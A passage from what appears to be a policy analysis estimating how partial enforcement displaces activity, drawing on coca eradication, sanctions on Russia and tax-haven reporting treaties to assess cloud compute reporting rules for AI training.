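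They suspect that growers near a sprayed area feared their crops would be next. In an earlier interview study, growers said they knew spraying was under way because they could see the planes at the airport. This resembles the deterrence in Jersey City.

Dávalos and Morales found displacement only around indigenous reserves, where the government began to allow spraying in 2007. The change was associated with 24 more hectares of new coca in municipalities with reserves and 38 more in their neighbours. The increase in neighbours is weak evidence, because it is significant only at the 10% level and is not significant under the other definitions of a neighbour.

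Dávalos and Morales later published a journal version that reaches the same main conclusion with a slightly different model. They attribute the similarity between neighbouring municipalities to unmeasured conditions they share, instead of to the influence of one municipality's coca on the next. They estimate that spraying one hectare reduces coca by a total of 0.14 hectares in the sprayed municipality and its neighbours, compared with 0.16 in the working paper.

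Neither version used random assignment. The police sprayed where coca was most abundant, and an unusually large crop tends to shrink the following year whether or not anyone sprays it. Neighbouring municipalities often had large crops at the same time, so some of the apparent diffusion may be their crops returning to normal.

The study also could not have detected the kind of displacement that Friesendorf describes. If spraying removed 1,000 hectares and growers replaced them evenly across the 485 municipalities affected by coca, each would gain about two hectares, and the model would treat the increase as a nationwide change. If the coca moved to Peru, it would not appear in the data.

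### Rerouted trafficking in Mexico

In *Trafficking Networks and the Mexican Drug War*, Melissa Dell (2015) looked for displacement beyond neighbouring areas. The National Action Party (PAN) then held Mexico's presidency and led a crackdown on trafficking. Dell compared municipalities where PAN mayoral candidates narrowly won with those where they narrowly lost. Because chance largely decides very close elections, the two groups should otherwise have been similar. Drug-related violence rose substantially after narrow PAN victories, apparently because rival traffickers tried to seize territory from those the crackdown had weakened.

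Dell built a model to find where the drugs went. In it, traffickers take the cheapest route along Mexico's roads to the US border. A PAN victory raises the cost of passing through a municipality, and the model predicts which other roads traffickers will then use. Drug seizures and violence both rose along the predicted routes.

This design avoids the main weakness of a buffer area, which can miss trafficking that moves to a distant route. A regulator could do the same for compute by predicting, before a cloud rule took effect, which alternatives developers would choose. Growth in those alternatives, and not in others, would be much better evidence of displacement than a general rise in unmonitored compute.

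Enforcement can also cause harm further along a supply chain without displacing any trafficking. *Scarcity without Leviathan* (Castillo, Mejía and Restrepo, 2020) found that violence in Mexico rose in months when large seizures in Colombia made cocaine scarce. The effect was larger near the US border and in places where several cartels competed. The paper estimated that the decline in supply from Colombia could account for 10% to 14% of the increase in violence in Mexico between 2006 and 2009.

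Their explanation depends on demand falling little when the price rises. If 10% less cocaine reaches the market and the price rises 20%, sellers' revenue increases by 8%, and traffickers have more to fight over. A displacement ratio would not capture this harm, because it measures only activity that moves.

### Why coca returned far away

Demand also helps explain why coca can recede from the municipalities around a sprayed area and still return in another country. When eradication makes leaf scarce, its price rises until farmers elsewhere plant more or users buy less cocaine. The share that farmers elsewhere replace is

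displacement ratio = *s* ÷ (*s* + *d*)

where *s* is the number of extra hectares they plant for each 1% rise in the leaf price, and *d* is the number of hectares no longer needed because users buy less.

For coca, *d* is tiny. Most of a drug's value is added in the countries where people consume it, as Friesendorf points out, so traffickers can pay farmers much more without noticeably changing the street price. Suppose the world grows 200,000 hectares of coca, leaf makes up 1% of the street price, and consumption falls by 0.5% when the street price rises by 1%. A 1% rise in the leaf price then raises the street price by only 0.01% and reduces the area needed by 10 hectares. If farmers elsewhere respond to the same rise by planting 990 hectares, the ratio is 0.99. If eradication removed 40,000 hectares, the leaf price would rise by 40% and farmers elsewhere would replace 39,600 of those hectares.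 These figures are invented, but the real *s* is probably large too, because a poor farmer needs little more than land, seedlings and a buyer to start growing coca.

The higher price reaches growers everywhere, but the fear of spraying is strongest near the sprayed areas. A farmer in the next municipality may therefore plant less despite the higher price, while a farmer several hundred kilometres away has a reason only to plant more. The new grower is usually not the person who lost the crop, so this is mostly what Guerette calls replacement. Measuring only the surrounding area would capture the deterrence but miss the replacement.

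### Coca fields and AI chips

AI chips differ from coca in both *s* and *d*. A few companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the advanced ones. A new factory costs billions of dollars and takes years to build, so other producers could not quickly replace chips that a government kept off the market. Chips also make up a large share of the cost of training a model, so a higher chip price would reduce demand for chips more than a higher coca leaf price reduces demand for cocaine. These differences suggest that controlling chip production would cause much less displacement than coca eradication does, although smuggling could still change who gets the chips.

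Monitoring cloud providers is a different kind of control because it removes no chips from the market. A developer that leaves a monitored provider needs access to chips elsewhere, and the provider can rent the freed chips to another customer. Chips can also cross borders, or a foreign developer can use them remotely. Concentrated chip production therefore limits how much compute exists but does little to keep a developer in the monitored part of the market.

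For such a developer, the nearest equivalent of the Colombian coca farmer is a foreign cloud company with spare chips. Traffickers needed a few years to build a new supply of leaf in Colombia, whereas a developer could rent existing chips abroad as soon as it found a provider with enough of them.

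## Export sanctions on Russia after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments banned a large share of their exports to Russia, and new supply routes appeared within months. This case is closer to compute controls than the coca case is, because the goods included computer chips, companies did most of the buying, and customs offices recorded much of the trade. The covered channel is trade from the countries that imposed bans, and the uncovered channel is trade from everywhere else.

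### What the coalition banned

*The Limited Effectiveness of Sanctions on Russia* (Funke and Wende, 2025) counts 37 economies in the sanctions coalition, including the EU, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Canada. China, India and Turkey did not join. The bans covered semiconductors, communications equipment, precision instruments, transport equipment and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the banned goods made up 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value.

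Exports from coalition countries would not have fallen to zero even if every exporter had obeyed the bans, because the bans had exceptions. Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov (2024) note in *Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* that the EU banned luxury clothing only above a certain price, typically €300, exempted some goods on health grounds, and let exporters complete some existing contracts. The United States also extended its controls abroad. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *To Comply or Not to Comply* that a listed product made in another country could still need a US licence if the product or the factory used American technology.

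### Diversion and evasion

A Russian company that used to buy a German machine part could instead buy a similar part from a Chinese manufacturer, or the same German part from a trader in Turkey. It could also arrange for a German exporter to send the part overland to Kazakhstan and have the lorry unload in Russia on the way.

Buying from the Chinese manufacturer is normally lawful, and economists call it trade diversion. The other two options are evasion. *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) defines diversion as any switch of supplier that follows a change in trade costs. Circumvention, its term for evasion, is the special case in which the banned product itself arrives through a country that has not imposed sanctions. *Escaping Protectionism* (Scheckenhofer, Teti and Wanner) builds the same distinction into a model of world trade. It compares actual enforcement with two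 hypothetical cases, one in which nobody re-exports banned goods and one in which nothing restrains re-exporting.

Diversion and evasion both raise the displacement ratio. Coalition governments can reduce evasion by policing their own exporters and the traders who buy from them, but to stop diversion they would have to persuade or pressure China.

### How researchers trace the goods

Chupilkin and colleagues looked for sanctions evasion through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, which share a customs union with Russia, so goods can cross the border with few checks. They used a triple-difference design, which compares trade before and after the bans, in banned goods and other goods, and with these three countries and the rest of the world. Suppose EU exports of banned goods to Armenia tripled while other EU exports to Armenia doubled. A booming Armenian economy might explain the doubling,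 but not the extra increase in banned goods. If banned goods did not outpace other goods in the rest of the world, a global trend cannot explain the extra increase either. In the actual data, EU and UK exports of banned goods to the three countries ended up roughly 25% to 45% higher, relative to other goods, than expected from trade before the bans and trends elsewhere. The new routes took two to four months to set up.

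When goods disappear in transit, the exporting country records a sale and the importing country records nothing. Between 2017 and 2021 the two sets of records roughly matched. Armenia and Kyrgyzstan, for example, recorded between 89% and 110% of the vehicle parts that the EU and UK reported sending them. In 2022 they recorded 30%. Across the three countries, more than $2 billion of goods went missing in 2022 and again in 2023, about half of the abnormal increase in exports to them. The goods most likely stayed in Russia, which lies on the overland route. Chupilkin and colleagues ran the same test on India, which has no land border with the customs union, and found no significant increase in missing goods.

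They also checked whether exporters were misdeclaring banned goods as similar exempt ones, such as an industrial X-ray machine as a dental one. This practice did not seem to matter much overall.

Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, objects that studies of this kind examine a country's imports from the EU and its exports to Russia separately. Ito tests whether a country that imports more of a product from the EU also exports more of that product to Russia, and whether this link became stronger for banned goods after 2022. The link became only slightly stronger. For most of the countries Ito tested, a 1% rise in imports from the EU went with a rise of 0.02% to 0.03% in exports to Russia. Ito concludes that re-export was limited and that most of the growth came from alternative suppliers.

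Egorov and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion using Russian customs records, which list where a shipment came from and where the goods were made. Russia's imports of banned products from friendly countries such as China and Turkey rose by nearly 150%. Almost all of the increase was goods those countries had re-exported rather than made, and about two-thirds of it was goods made in the sanctioning countries.

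The customs records are better evidence on this point because they show origin directly. Ito's test covers Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, China, India and Turkey, but not Armenia, Kyrgyzstan, Hong Kong or the United Arab Emirates. It also relies on the transit country's import records, so it cannot detect goods that stay in Russia and never reach that country. Still, the results of Egorov and colleagues may reflect large percentage increases in many small trades. Chupilkin and colleagues found that, by total value, extra exports from China, Turkey and other neutral countries filled more of the gap than those from the three customs-union countries.

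Both kinds of evidence would be useful for AI hardware, since smugglers have moved AI chips through third countries too. A regulator could compare the chips a manufacturer ships to a reseller with the chips that turn up in that reseller's data centres. Neither method would detect a developer that rents chips abroad, because no goods cross a border.

### How much trade moved

Emlinger and Lefebvre report that the EU's share of Russian imports of targeted products fell from 76% in 2021 to 17% in 2023, while China's share rose from 25% to more than 63%. The two 2021 shares add up to 101%, so they cannot both be shares of the same total, but the shift is large enough to leave little doubt about its direction. Imports from Turkey more than tripled, and those from Armenia grew about elevenfold.

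The total value of targeted imports rose after the invasion, while imports of other products fell. The war also increased Russia's need for the targeted goods, so this rise doesn't show that the bans failed. To allow for the increased need, Egorov and colleagues compared banned products with similar products that nobody had banned. On that comparison, total imports of banned products were 27% lower through 2023 than they would otherwise have been. Imports of the same goods directly from the countries that had banned them fell by 55%.

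Egorov and colleagues conclude from these two percentages that Russia made up about half of the loss. The arithmetic is 1 − 27/55 = 0.51, which would be the displacement ratio if every banned product had previously come only from countries that later banned it. But some had already come from elsewhere, so the two percentages have different bases. The increase of nearly 150% from friendly countries makes it possible to correct for this:

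1. Set Russia's pre-war imports of these products at 100, and let *S* be the part that came from countries that later banned them. Assume that the rest, 100 − *S*, came from friendly countries.
2. The covered channel then fell by 0.55*S*, and the uncovered channel rose by 1.5 × (100 − *S*).
3. The difference between the two must equal the total fall of 27, which gives *S* = 86.3.
4. The covered channel therefore fell by 47.5 and the uncovered channel rose by 20.5.
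5. The displacement ratio is 20.5 ÷ 47.5 = 0.43.

If two-thirds of the increase was re-exported coalition goods, evasion accounts for about 0.29 of this ratio. The result is rough because the three percentages are averages from separate regressions and may not add up exactly. It may also be slightly low, since goods lost in transit probably do not appear in Russian import records. It is still well below the ratio of about 1 in the popular account of coca.

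The goods that got through did not fully replace the old supply. Russian firms that had relied on banned imports lost 14% of their revenue compared with other firms. Those in science and technology lost about 20%, and competitors did not make up the difference.

### Military components

Displacement was much greater for the goods the coalition most wanted to keep from Russia. Emlinger and Lefebvre calculated how much of the lost volume of each product other suppliers replaced. Those suppliers replaced all of the lost volume for 37% of sanctioned products, but for 73% of "strategic" ones, which Russia uses in weapons or needs to make them. They did the same for 33% of products that were not under sanctions, so some of the switch to new suppliers had other causes, such as the financial sanctions or Western companies' decisions to leave Russia.

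*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) tracked goods under 45 product codes that coalition governments consider most important on the battlefield, including chips, radios and navigation equipment. Russia's imports of these goods averaged $1.04 billion a month before the bans, fell to an average of $565 million a month in the first five months after them, and were back to an average of $1.04 billion a month by late 2022.

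Bilousova and colleagues put the decline in 2023 at only 10%, but their total for January to October 2023, $8.77 billion, averages $877 million a month, 16% below the pre-war average. The 10% figure appears to include the strong months at the end of 2022. But the pre-war average is unusually high because Russia stocked up in the last quarter of 2021, when it bought $1.59 billion a month. Without that quarter, the average is about $890 million, and the decline almost disappears. For a longer list of 485 critical components, the reported fall was 28.8%.

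Companies based in coalition countries were still the ultimate producers of 43.9% of the battlefield goods that Russia imported in those ten months. Factories in coalition countries made 20.9% of the goods, sellers there handled 9.7%, and only 4.8% were shipped from coalition territory. About 27% came from factories elsewhere, mostly in China, producing for coalition companies. If a Chinese factory makes an American-designed chip and customs records list its origin as China, its sale to Russia looks like lawful diversion but may break US law. Bilousova and colleagues point out that exemptions make some such sales legal, so their figures do not measure violations.

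Coalition producers made 95% of the nearly 2,800 foreign parts that Ukraine's anti-corruption agency had documented in Russian weapons. Russia had found new sellers of these parts but few new producers. The coalition could still have cut off most of the supply if it had been able to control where the parts went after the first sale.

### What Russian buyers paid

Importing goods by new routes cost Russia more. Emlinger and Lefebvre compared the prices Russia paid with those other countries paid for the same product from the same place. By this comparison, Russia's prices rose after the invasion by 13% on average, by 22% for goods from countries that had not imposed sanctions, and by 122% for strategic goods from those countries.

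Transport and insurance added about 3% to the average price, and the exporters' own prices rose by 9%. Emlinger and Lefebvre conclude that suppliers mainly raised their profit margins once Western competitors were gone. In their estimates for strategic goods from countries without sanctions, however, the price at departure rose by about 45%, and the ratio of the price on arrival to the price at departure rose by about 53%, which together give the 122% rise in the price on arrival. Ordinary freight is unlikely to add half the value of a shipment of electronics, so the second increase may include payments to intermediaries.

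Chupilkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in trade through Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The average price of EU goods sold to these countries rose by about 3%, while the average price of their exports to Russia rose by about 70%. Both studies calculate prices by dividing a shipment's value by its quantity, so part of the 70% increase may reflect a shift to more expensive product models.

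These mark-ups are a real-world measure of *c*, the extra cost of the uncovered channel. Russia's arms makers kept buying at more than twice the old price because they would often have had to go without otherwise. The same mark-up would raise the cost of a $50 million training run to $111 million. Few developers would pay that to avoid filing a report, but a military contractor might if a rule shut it out of the covered channel altogether.

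### Why the estimates differ

The lowest estimates count only evasion. Chupilkin and colleagues calculate that the extra exports to the three customs-union countries, including the goods lost in transit, equaled about 10% of the direct trade the EU and UK had lost. But the share exceeded half for more than 450 product codes and was well over 100% for portable computers.

Lukaszuk's *You can smuggle but you can't hide* gives a similar figure for Russia's ban on many Western foods, imposed in response to the West's 2014 sanctions. Lukaszuk estimates that smugglers brought in $482 million worth, or 8.56% of the $5.63 billion in lost trade, more than half of it through Belarus and Kazakhstan. Russian customs officers were supposed to stop those goods, whereas after 2022 their government wanted the sanctioned goods to arrive. The 2014 figure is therefore a poor guide to how much evasion to expect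 when the authorities at the destination are on the buyer's side.

| Study | Goods | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egorov and colleagues | All products the coalition banned | Imports compared with similar products | Roughly half of the loss offset (0.43 after the correction above) |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Products on EU lists | Share of products whose lost volume others fully replaced | 37% of sanctioned products, 73% of strategic ones |
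| Ito | EU-banned goods with possible military uses | Dollar value | Half of the 2022 fall offset |
| Bilousova and colleagues | 45 codes of battlefield goods | Dollar value | 2023 imports 16% below the pre-war average |
| Chupilkin and colleagues | EU and UK goods sent through three countries | Dollar value | About 10% of lost trade rerouted |
| Lukaszuk | Western food that Russia banned in 2014 | Dollar value | 8.6% of lost trade smuggled |

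Ito also reports that friendly countries offset almost all of the EU's reduction in 2023. This seems to refer only to the further fall that year, because the underlying figures are year-on-year changes. It would not make up for the half that Russia had failed to replace in 2022.

Measuring in dollars makes displacement look larger when prices rise. If every battlefield good had cost 122% more, the $877 million Russia spent each month in 2023 would have bought only what $395 million bought before the war, less than half the usual amount. Russia probably fared better than that, because Emlinger and Lefebvre measured replacement by volume and still found that other suppliers had fully replaced most strategic products. But spending can recover almost fully even when the quantity bought has fallen substantially. Similarly, a developer's spending on foreign chips could rise even as the number of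 chips it can use falls, so a regulator should count H100-equivalents instead of dollars.

### Trade that stopped before the bans

The coalition imposed most of its bans in March and April 2022, but it warned from the start that it would add more, and it did. *Threat of Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) studied the later bans. Shipments of the affected goods averaged 34% below their expected level in the months before their own ban took effect, and 47% below it afterwards. Most of the drop therefore came while the trade was still legal. Exporters probably saw little point in continuing trade that their government might soon ban. They could often guess which products were at risk, because once one country had banned a product, others tended to follow.

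Trade also fell in goods that the exporting country had never banned. Egorov and colleagues looked at products that at least one coalition country had banned and another had not. Among products first banned in March 2022, shipments from the coalition countries that never joined the ban fell by an average of 34%. For products first banned in April, the effect faded after about three months. Egorov and colleagues estimate that the escalation after April 2022 reduced Russia's imports by almost $36 billion by the end of 2023, or about a month and a half's worth. Two-thirds of this reduction came from goods that were only under threat of a ban.

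This is what Clarke and Weisburd call a diffusion of benefits, and it was much larger than the drop in vandalism on buses without cameras. It depended on exporters' uncertainty about which bans would follow, and it weakened as they learned to predict them. A government that hinted at wider compute rules might similarly make cloud providers cautious about customers the current rules don't cover. If a rule aims only to monitor training, however, much of that caution would be undesirable, because providers would turn away lawful customers.

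Buyers can anticipate bans too. Imports of soon-to-be-banned products from friendly countries rose by 0.26 log points before any country had banned them. Egorov and colleagues convert this to 23%, but 0.26 log points is about 30%. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the fall in direct trade, because most of the rerouting estimates lost statistical significance when they removed all affected trade from the comparison group. Russia's purchases in late 2021 are a clearer example of buying early, and the Russian government had the advantage of knowing its own plans.

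### Pressure on intermediaries

Coalition governments later targeted the intermediaries. The EU restricted the transit of dual-use goods through Russia in February 2023 and extended the restriction to industrial goods in June. The United States and others threatened secondary sanctions against foreign firms that helped Russia. Chupilkin and colleagues found that the excess of banned goods going to the three customs-union countries began to shrink in March 2023. Dual-use goods also went missing in transit less often than the trend in other goods would have predicted, but some still disappeared. The timing fits the transit restrictions but does not separate their effect from that of the threatened sanctions.

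Some of this trade may have moved again. In Ito's estimates, Kazakhstan's exports of dual-use goods to Russia were unusually high in 2022 and 2023 but not detectably so in 2024, while China's exports of some banned goods stayed high. Ito did not test whether one trend caused the other.

Banks seem to have helped limit rerouting. In some trades, a bank in the buyer's country issues a letter of credit guaranteeing payment and a bank in the seller's country confirms it, and both must run know-your-customer checks. Chupilkin and colleagues found much less rerouting of products that traders usually finance this way. These products may differ in other ways, but the finding suggests that checks by a regulated intermediary can discourage evasion even when the goods are hard to track.

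Those checks work only if the customer cannot easily find an intermediary that doesn't make them. Li and colleagues studied exporters in India, Mexico and Vietnam, none of which joined the sanctions. Local subsidiaries of multinationals from sanctioning countries cut their exports of banned products to Russia by 54% relative to other products, while domestically owned firms increased theirs by 48%. The three countries' total exports of banned products did not fall significantly compared with other products. A US rule that covered the foreign data centres of American cloud companies could have the same result, with customers moving to a locally owned provider in the same city. The United States would have more influence over that provider if the provider still needed American chips.

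## Bank-reporting treaties and deposits in tax havens

Bank-reporting treaties resemble cloud customer checks in form more than export sanctions do, because the treaties ban nothing. A French resident may legally keep money in Switzerland but must declare the income from it in France. Banks in France automatically report their customers' investment income to the tax authority, so a French resident can hide such income only in a bank that does not report it. For decades, banks in tax havens such as Switzerland, Singapore and the Cayman Islands did not report it.

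After 2009, governments extended reporting to banks in tax havens through a patchwork of treaties that left many havens uncovered. From 2016, more than 100 countries began to apply a common standard. Havens that exchange information with the depositor's home country are the covered channel, and any other place where the money can go unreported is the uncovered channel.

### The treaties of 2009

In April 2009 the G20 group of large economies threatened tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties on exchanging bank information. Havens signed more than 300 by the end of the year. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy*, made the first quantitative assessment of these treaties. They calculate that linking 52 havens with every other country would have taken about 11,000 treaties. By mid-2011, new treaties and changes in havens' laws had made information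 exchange possible between about 1,000 of these pairs of countries. Almost a third of the treaties that havens signed in 2009 were with other havens and did nothing to help non-haven countries collect tax.

The treaties were also weak because a tax authority had to name a particular taxpayer and show grounds for suspicion before it could get information. The United States made only 894 requests between 2006 and 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

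France and Switzerland agreed to exchange information in August 2009. In recordings from the following months, one of France's richest people and a wealth manager discussed two undeclared Swiss accounts worth $160 million. The manager thought that leaving the money in Switzerland and bringing it back to France were both too risky, and suggested moving it to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The money went back to France only after the recordings became public.

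To find out how common such moves were, Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. The data gave the deposits that residents of each country held in each of 13 havens, every quarter from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. Their basic equation was

log(*D*) = α + β*S* + γ + θ + ε

where *D* is the deposits of one country's residents in one haven at the end of a quarter, and *S* is 1 if the two places have a treaty and 0 if they do not. The term γ absorbs permanent features of each pair, such as distance, and θ absorbs shocks that affect every pair in the same quarter, such as the financial crisis. The estimate of β was −0.1156, which means that a treaty reduced deposits by about 11% relative to pairs without one. Companies with no reason to react owned perhaps half of the deposits, so tax evaders' own deposits probably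 fell by about 22%. Deposits between banks, which play no part in personal tax evasion, did not respond to treaties, so a general decline in the havens that signed is an unlikely explanation.

The money mostly moved to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by 1.2% in havens that had no treaty with it, and had no effect on their deposits in havens that did. Between 2007 and 2011, deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met international standards, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. Total deposits in havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion.

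Estimates that weight each treaty by the deposits it covers give a rough displacement ratio. Suppose French residents hold 100 units of money in havens, including 10 in a haven that then signs a treaty with France. The estimates imply that this haven loses about 1.4 units and the others together gain about 1.1, a ratio of 0.8. The estimated gain is significant only at the 10% level, so the data are also compatible with a ratio of 1.

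Some evaders could have declared their money without moving it, which deposit figures would not show. Swiss records suggest that few did. Residents of EU countries declared only about 10% to 20% of the interest they earned in Switzerland, and the share rose no faster for residents of countries that had signed a treaty.

An earlier European measure had also covered only some havens. From 2005, Switzerland and several other havens withheld tax on undeclared interest earned by EU residents. According to *Tax evasion and Swiss bank deposits*, the EU Tax Observatory's summary of another study by Johannesen, EU residents' Swiss deposits fell by 30% to 40% relative to other Swiss deposits around the time the tax began. Money displaced by the 2009 treaties went only to havens that had no treaty with the depositor's country and were outside the European scheme, such as Hong Kong and Singapore. Because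 the havens that signed the fewest treaties gained customers, havens had a reason to stop at the required 12. Johannesen and Zucman argued for a single agreement covering all havens.

### The Common Reporting Standard

The Common Reporting Standard, which the OECD published in 2014, came close to that. A bank must identify accounts that belong to non-residents and report their balances, interest, dividends and sale proceeds to its own tax authority every year. That authority passes the data to the owner's home country without waiting for a request. If a shell company holds the account, the bank must identify the people who control it. In 2025, 125 tax administrations took part, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026), a review for the EU Tax Observatory. The United States does not take part. It has its own law requiring foreign banks to report on American customers,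 but it sends much less information in return.

Parra Ramirez (2019) argues that a broad network of bank-reporting treaties leaves fewer places to hide assets. If so, the remaining gaps should attract money, and the largest gap is the United States.

Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020), in *Cross border tax evasion after the common reporting standard*, found that the reporting standard reduced deposits in tax havens by 11.5% and that the United States became an attractive destination. In the working paper version, they estimated the fall at 11.9%, or about $46 billion in the six havens they studied. Deposits in the United States rose by 10.9%, or about $60 billion, relative to other non-haven countries, but they found no significant rise in Britain, Luxembourg, Guernsey, Hong Kong or Switzerland, all of which had adopted the standard. Lee (2019), in *Hide-and-Seek*, also found money moving to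 the United States and a few havens that did not comply.

Dividing $60 billion by $46 billion gives a displacement ratio of 1.3, but this figure is unreliable. The standard error of the American estimate implies a range from roughly zero to $120 billion. The United States was also the only country in its position, so anything else that drew foreign deposits there in 2016 would look like an effect of the standard. Casi and colleagues caution against attributing the whole increase to the standard.

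### Whether wider coverage worked better

Data on deposits do not bear out the lesson the history suggests, that partial coverage moved the money around and wide coverage brought much of it into view. *Hidden Treasures* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019) and *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2023) measured the fall in haven deposits under automatic exchange. Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz (2023) cite another estimate by O'Reilly and colleagues. The 2019 update of *Tax Evasion in New Disguise* (Menkhoff and Miethe, 2017) examined both periods.

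| Study | Rule | Fall in haven deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Johannesen and Zucman | Treaties on request | 11% |
| Menkhoff and Miethe | Treaties on request | 27.5%, fading over time |
| Casi and colleagues | Common Reporting Standard | 11.5% |
| O'Reilly and colleagues, cited by Bénétrix and colleagues | Automatic exchange | 22% |
| Beer and colleagues | Automatic exchange | 25% |
| Alstadsæter and colleagues | Common Reporting Standard | 26% |

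The estimates vary as much within each period as between them. Beer and colleagues found a much larger effect from automatic exchange than from exchange on request, but Menkhoff and Miethe found that the initial reactions to the two were very similar. Menkhoff and Miethe suspect that evaders adapt to each new measure by finding another way to hide their money.

Deposits are a poor measure of compliance, however, because they don't change when an evader declares an offshore account and leaves the money in it. A better measure is how much wealth is still hidden. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) measured this for Denmark by matching about 650,000 foreign bank reports a year to Danish records of income, wealth and international transfers.

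To measure how much money returned to Denmark, the researchers compared transfers that Danes received from their own accounts in havens with transfers from other people's accounts there, such as wages and fees. The two moved in parallel from 2005 to 2012. After the G20 endorsed automatic exchange in 2013, transfers from people's own accounts rose by 150% relative to the others. Almost all of the increase came from the richest 1% of taxpayers. The recipients' reported wealth in Denmark rose by the amount transferred, which suggests they had previously hidden the money.

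Boas and colleagues estimate that, of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden, Danes brought about 40% back to Denmark and began to declare another 20%. The tax authority could find a further 10% by auditing people whose returns did not match the bank reports. That leaves about 30% that the authority could not detect. Some of this 30% probably never moved and stayed hidden because its bank failed to report it. Even if all of it had moved to escape the standard, the displacement ratio would be about 0.3, compared with roughly 0.8 for the treaties.

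The Danish result supports the lesson about coverage, but it comes from one small country with an efficient tax authority. Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* warns that countries less able to process the reports may benefit less. Boas and colleagues reply that the same banks send reports in the same format to more than 100 countries, and cite newer studies from France, South Africa and Colombia that also point to large improvements. The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* used the Danish result to build global scenarios. Parrinello's summary of the evidence is that total offshore wealth has not fallen, but the hidden part has. The Danish data end in 2019, so they cannot rule out the slow adaptation that Menkhoff and Miethe describe.

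Reporting became automatic at the same time as coverage widened, so it is also unclear how much of the improvement came from wider coverage. The 2005 European scheme was automatic but covered few havens, and money moved to the others. Menkhoff and Miethe found that treaties to share information on request had no further effect on deposits if they were signed after 2010, when the network was already larger. The people most likely to react may have moved their money by then. Still, both results suggest that wider coverage and automatic reporting would each have achieved little without the other.

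### The gaps that remained

Some money moved into assets that banks do not report. Parrinello writes that about 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016, or some $45 billion, went into British property. British property alone thus accounts for a displacement ratio of 0.09. Governments have responded by widening the standard again. As of January 2026, 75 countries had committed to exchanging data on crypto-assets and 50 to exchanging data on property, under rules due to take effect in 2027.

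Other owners stayed with the same bank but changed how it classified them. A bank does not have to name the people behind a company that does "active" business, and the company declares whether it is active. Langenmayr and Zyska (2021) found that deposits in havens rose after a country began selling citizenship to investors. This is indirect evidence that evaders use a new passport to have their accounts reported to the wrong country.

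Using leaked records from a bank in the Isle of Man, Parrinello reports that the bank itself did not have to report 81% of the wealth it held for residents of participating countries. The standard let it leave the reporting to investment funds, trust companies and other small firms, some of which were controlled by the clients they were supposed to report. A cloud rule would have the same weakness if a provider could leave its checks to a reseller that the customer owned.

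A country can also join the standard and barely enforce it. Alstadsæter and colleagues studied transfers to Norway from accounts in 41 havens and singled out accounts whose direct owner was in a second haven, such as a Swiss account belonging to a Cayman company. After reporting began, transfers from these accounts rose by up to 73% where the haven enforced the standard strictly and did not change where enforcement was weak. Havens chose their own level of enforcement, so other differences between them may have contributed. Still, the list of countries that had joined a compute rule would probably overstate how much of the market the rule covered.

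### Money compared with training runs

A depositor can move money in a day at almost no cost, and a bank in Singapore can accept any amount. A developer who wants to leave a monitored cloud provider has to find thousands of available chips, the power to run them, and staff to set up the work. The cost of moving, *c*, is therefore much higher for compute, so a partial cloud rule should displace a smaller share of activity than the 2009 treaties did, at least until new data centres open.

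Reporting also imposed a heavier burden, *m*, on most people with offshore wealth than it would on most AI developers. According to Parrinello, owners had failed to declare more than 90% of that wealth before the reforms, so they faced back taxes and penalties. But they could comply by paying what they owed, and keep the rest. A front company renting chips for a banned military contractor does not have that option, and it would probably behave like the owners of the 30% of offshore wealth that is still hidden.

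Wide coverage would be easier for compute than for bank deposits. The reporting standard needed more than 100 countries, but going by Epoch AI's figures on chip ownership, a rule for five American companies would cover most of the world's AI computing power. A small gap would matter more for compute, however. If 1% of hidden wealth escapes reporting, governments lose 1% of the tax on it. One percent of the world's AI capacity is about 150,000 H100-equivalents, enough for about 15 simultaneous training runs of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP each.

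## Customer checks on cloud providers and the move to owned hardware

In January 2024 the United States proposed a reporting rule for cloud providers much like the one for banks. The government appears never to have adopted it, so nobody can measure how much training the rule would have displaced. A rough cost comparison suggests that it would have pushed few developers to buy their own chips.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

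Under the scheme Egan and Heim proposed in 2023, a provider would keep a running total of each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less compute than training a leading model requires or at least that much. An order for thousands of chips also usually goes through a sales team, so the provider would know about it in advance.

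The identity checks would extend to anyone who controls the customer or owns at least a quarter of it. Possible warning signs for the government's "high-risk" profile include being on the Entity List, strong ties to a country of concern, unclear funding, and a request for much more compute than current leading models require. Egan and Heim also wanted the Commerce Department to require a licence for above-threshold sales to anyone on the Entity List.

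Chip-hours are an imprecise guide to what a customer is training. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use can be two to four times the compute used for the model itself. A customer could therefore cross a 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP threshold with a model that took only a quarter to a half of that. Providers also cannot easily verify a customer's stated purpose, and some sell "confidential" services that hide the data even from the provider.

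Egan and Heim preferred monitoring the cloud to restricting chip sales partly because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while the US government cannot take back a chip after export. When a developer moves a training run from rented to owned chips, the government therefore loses a way to stop the run as well as a record of it.

### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

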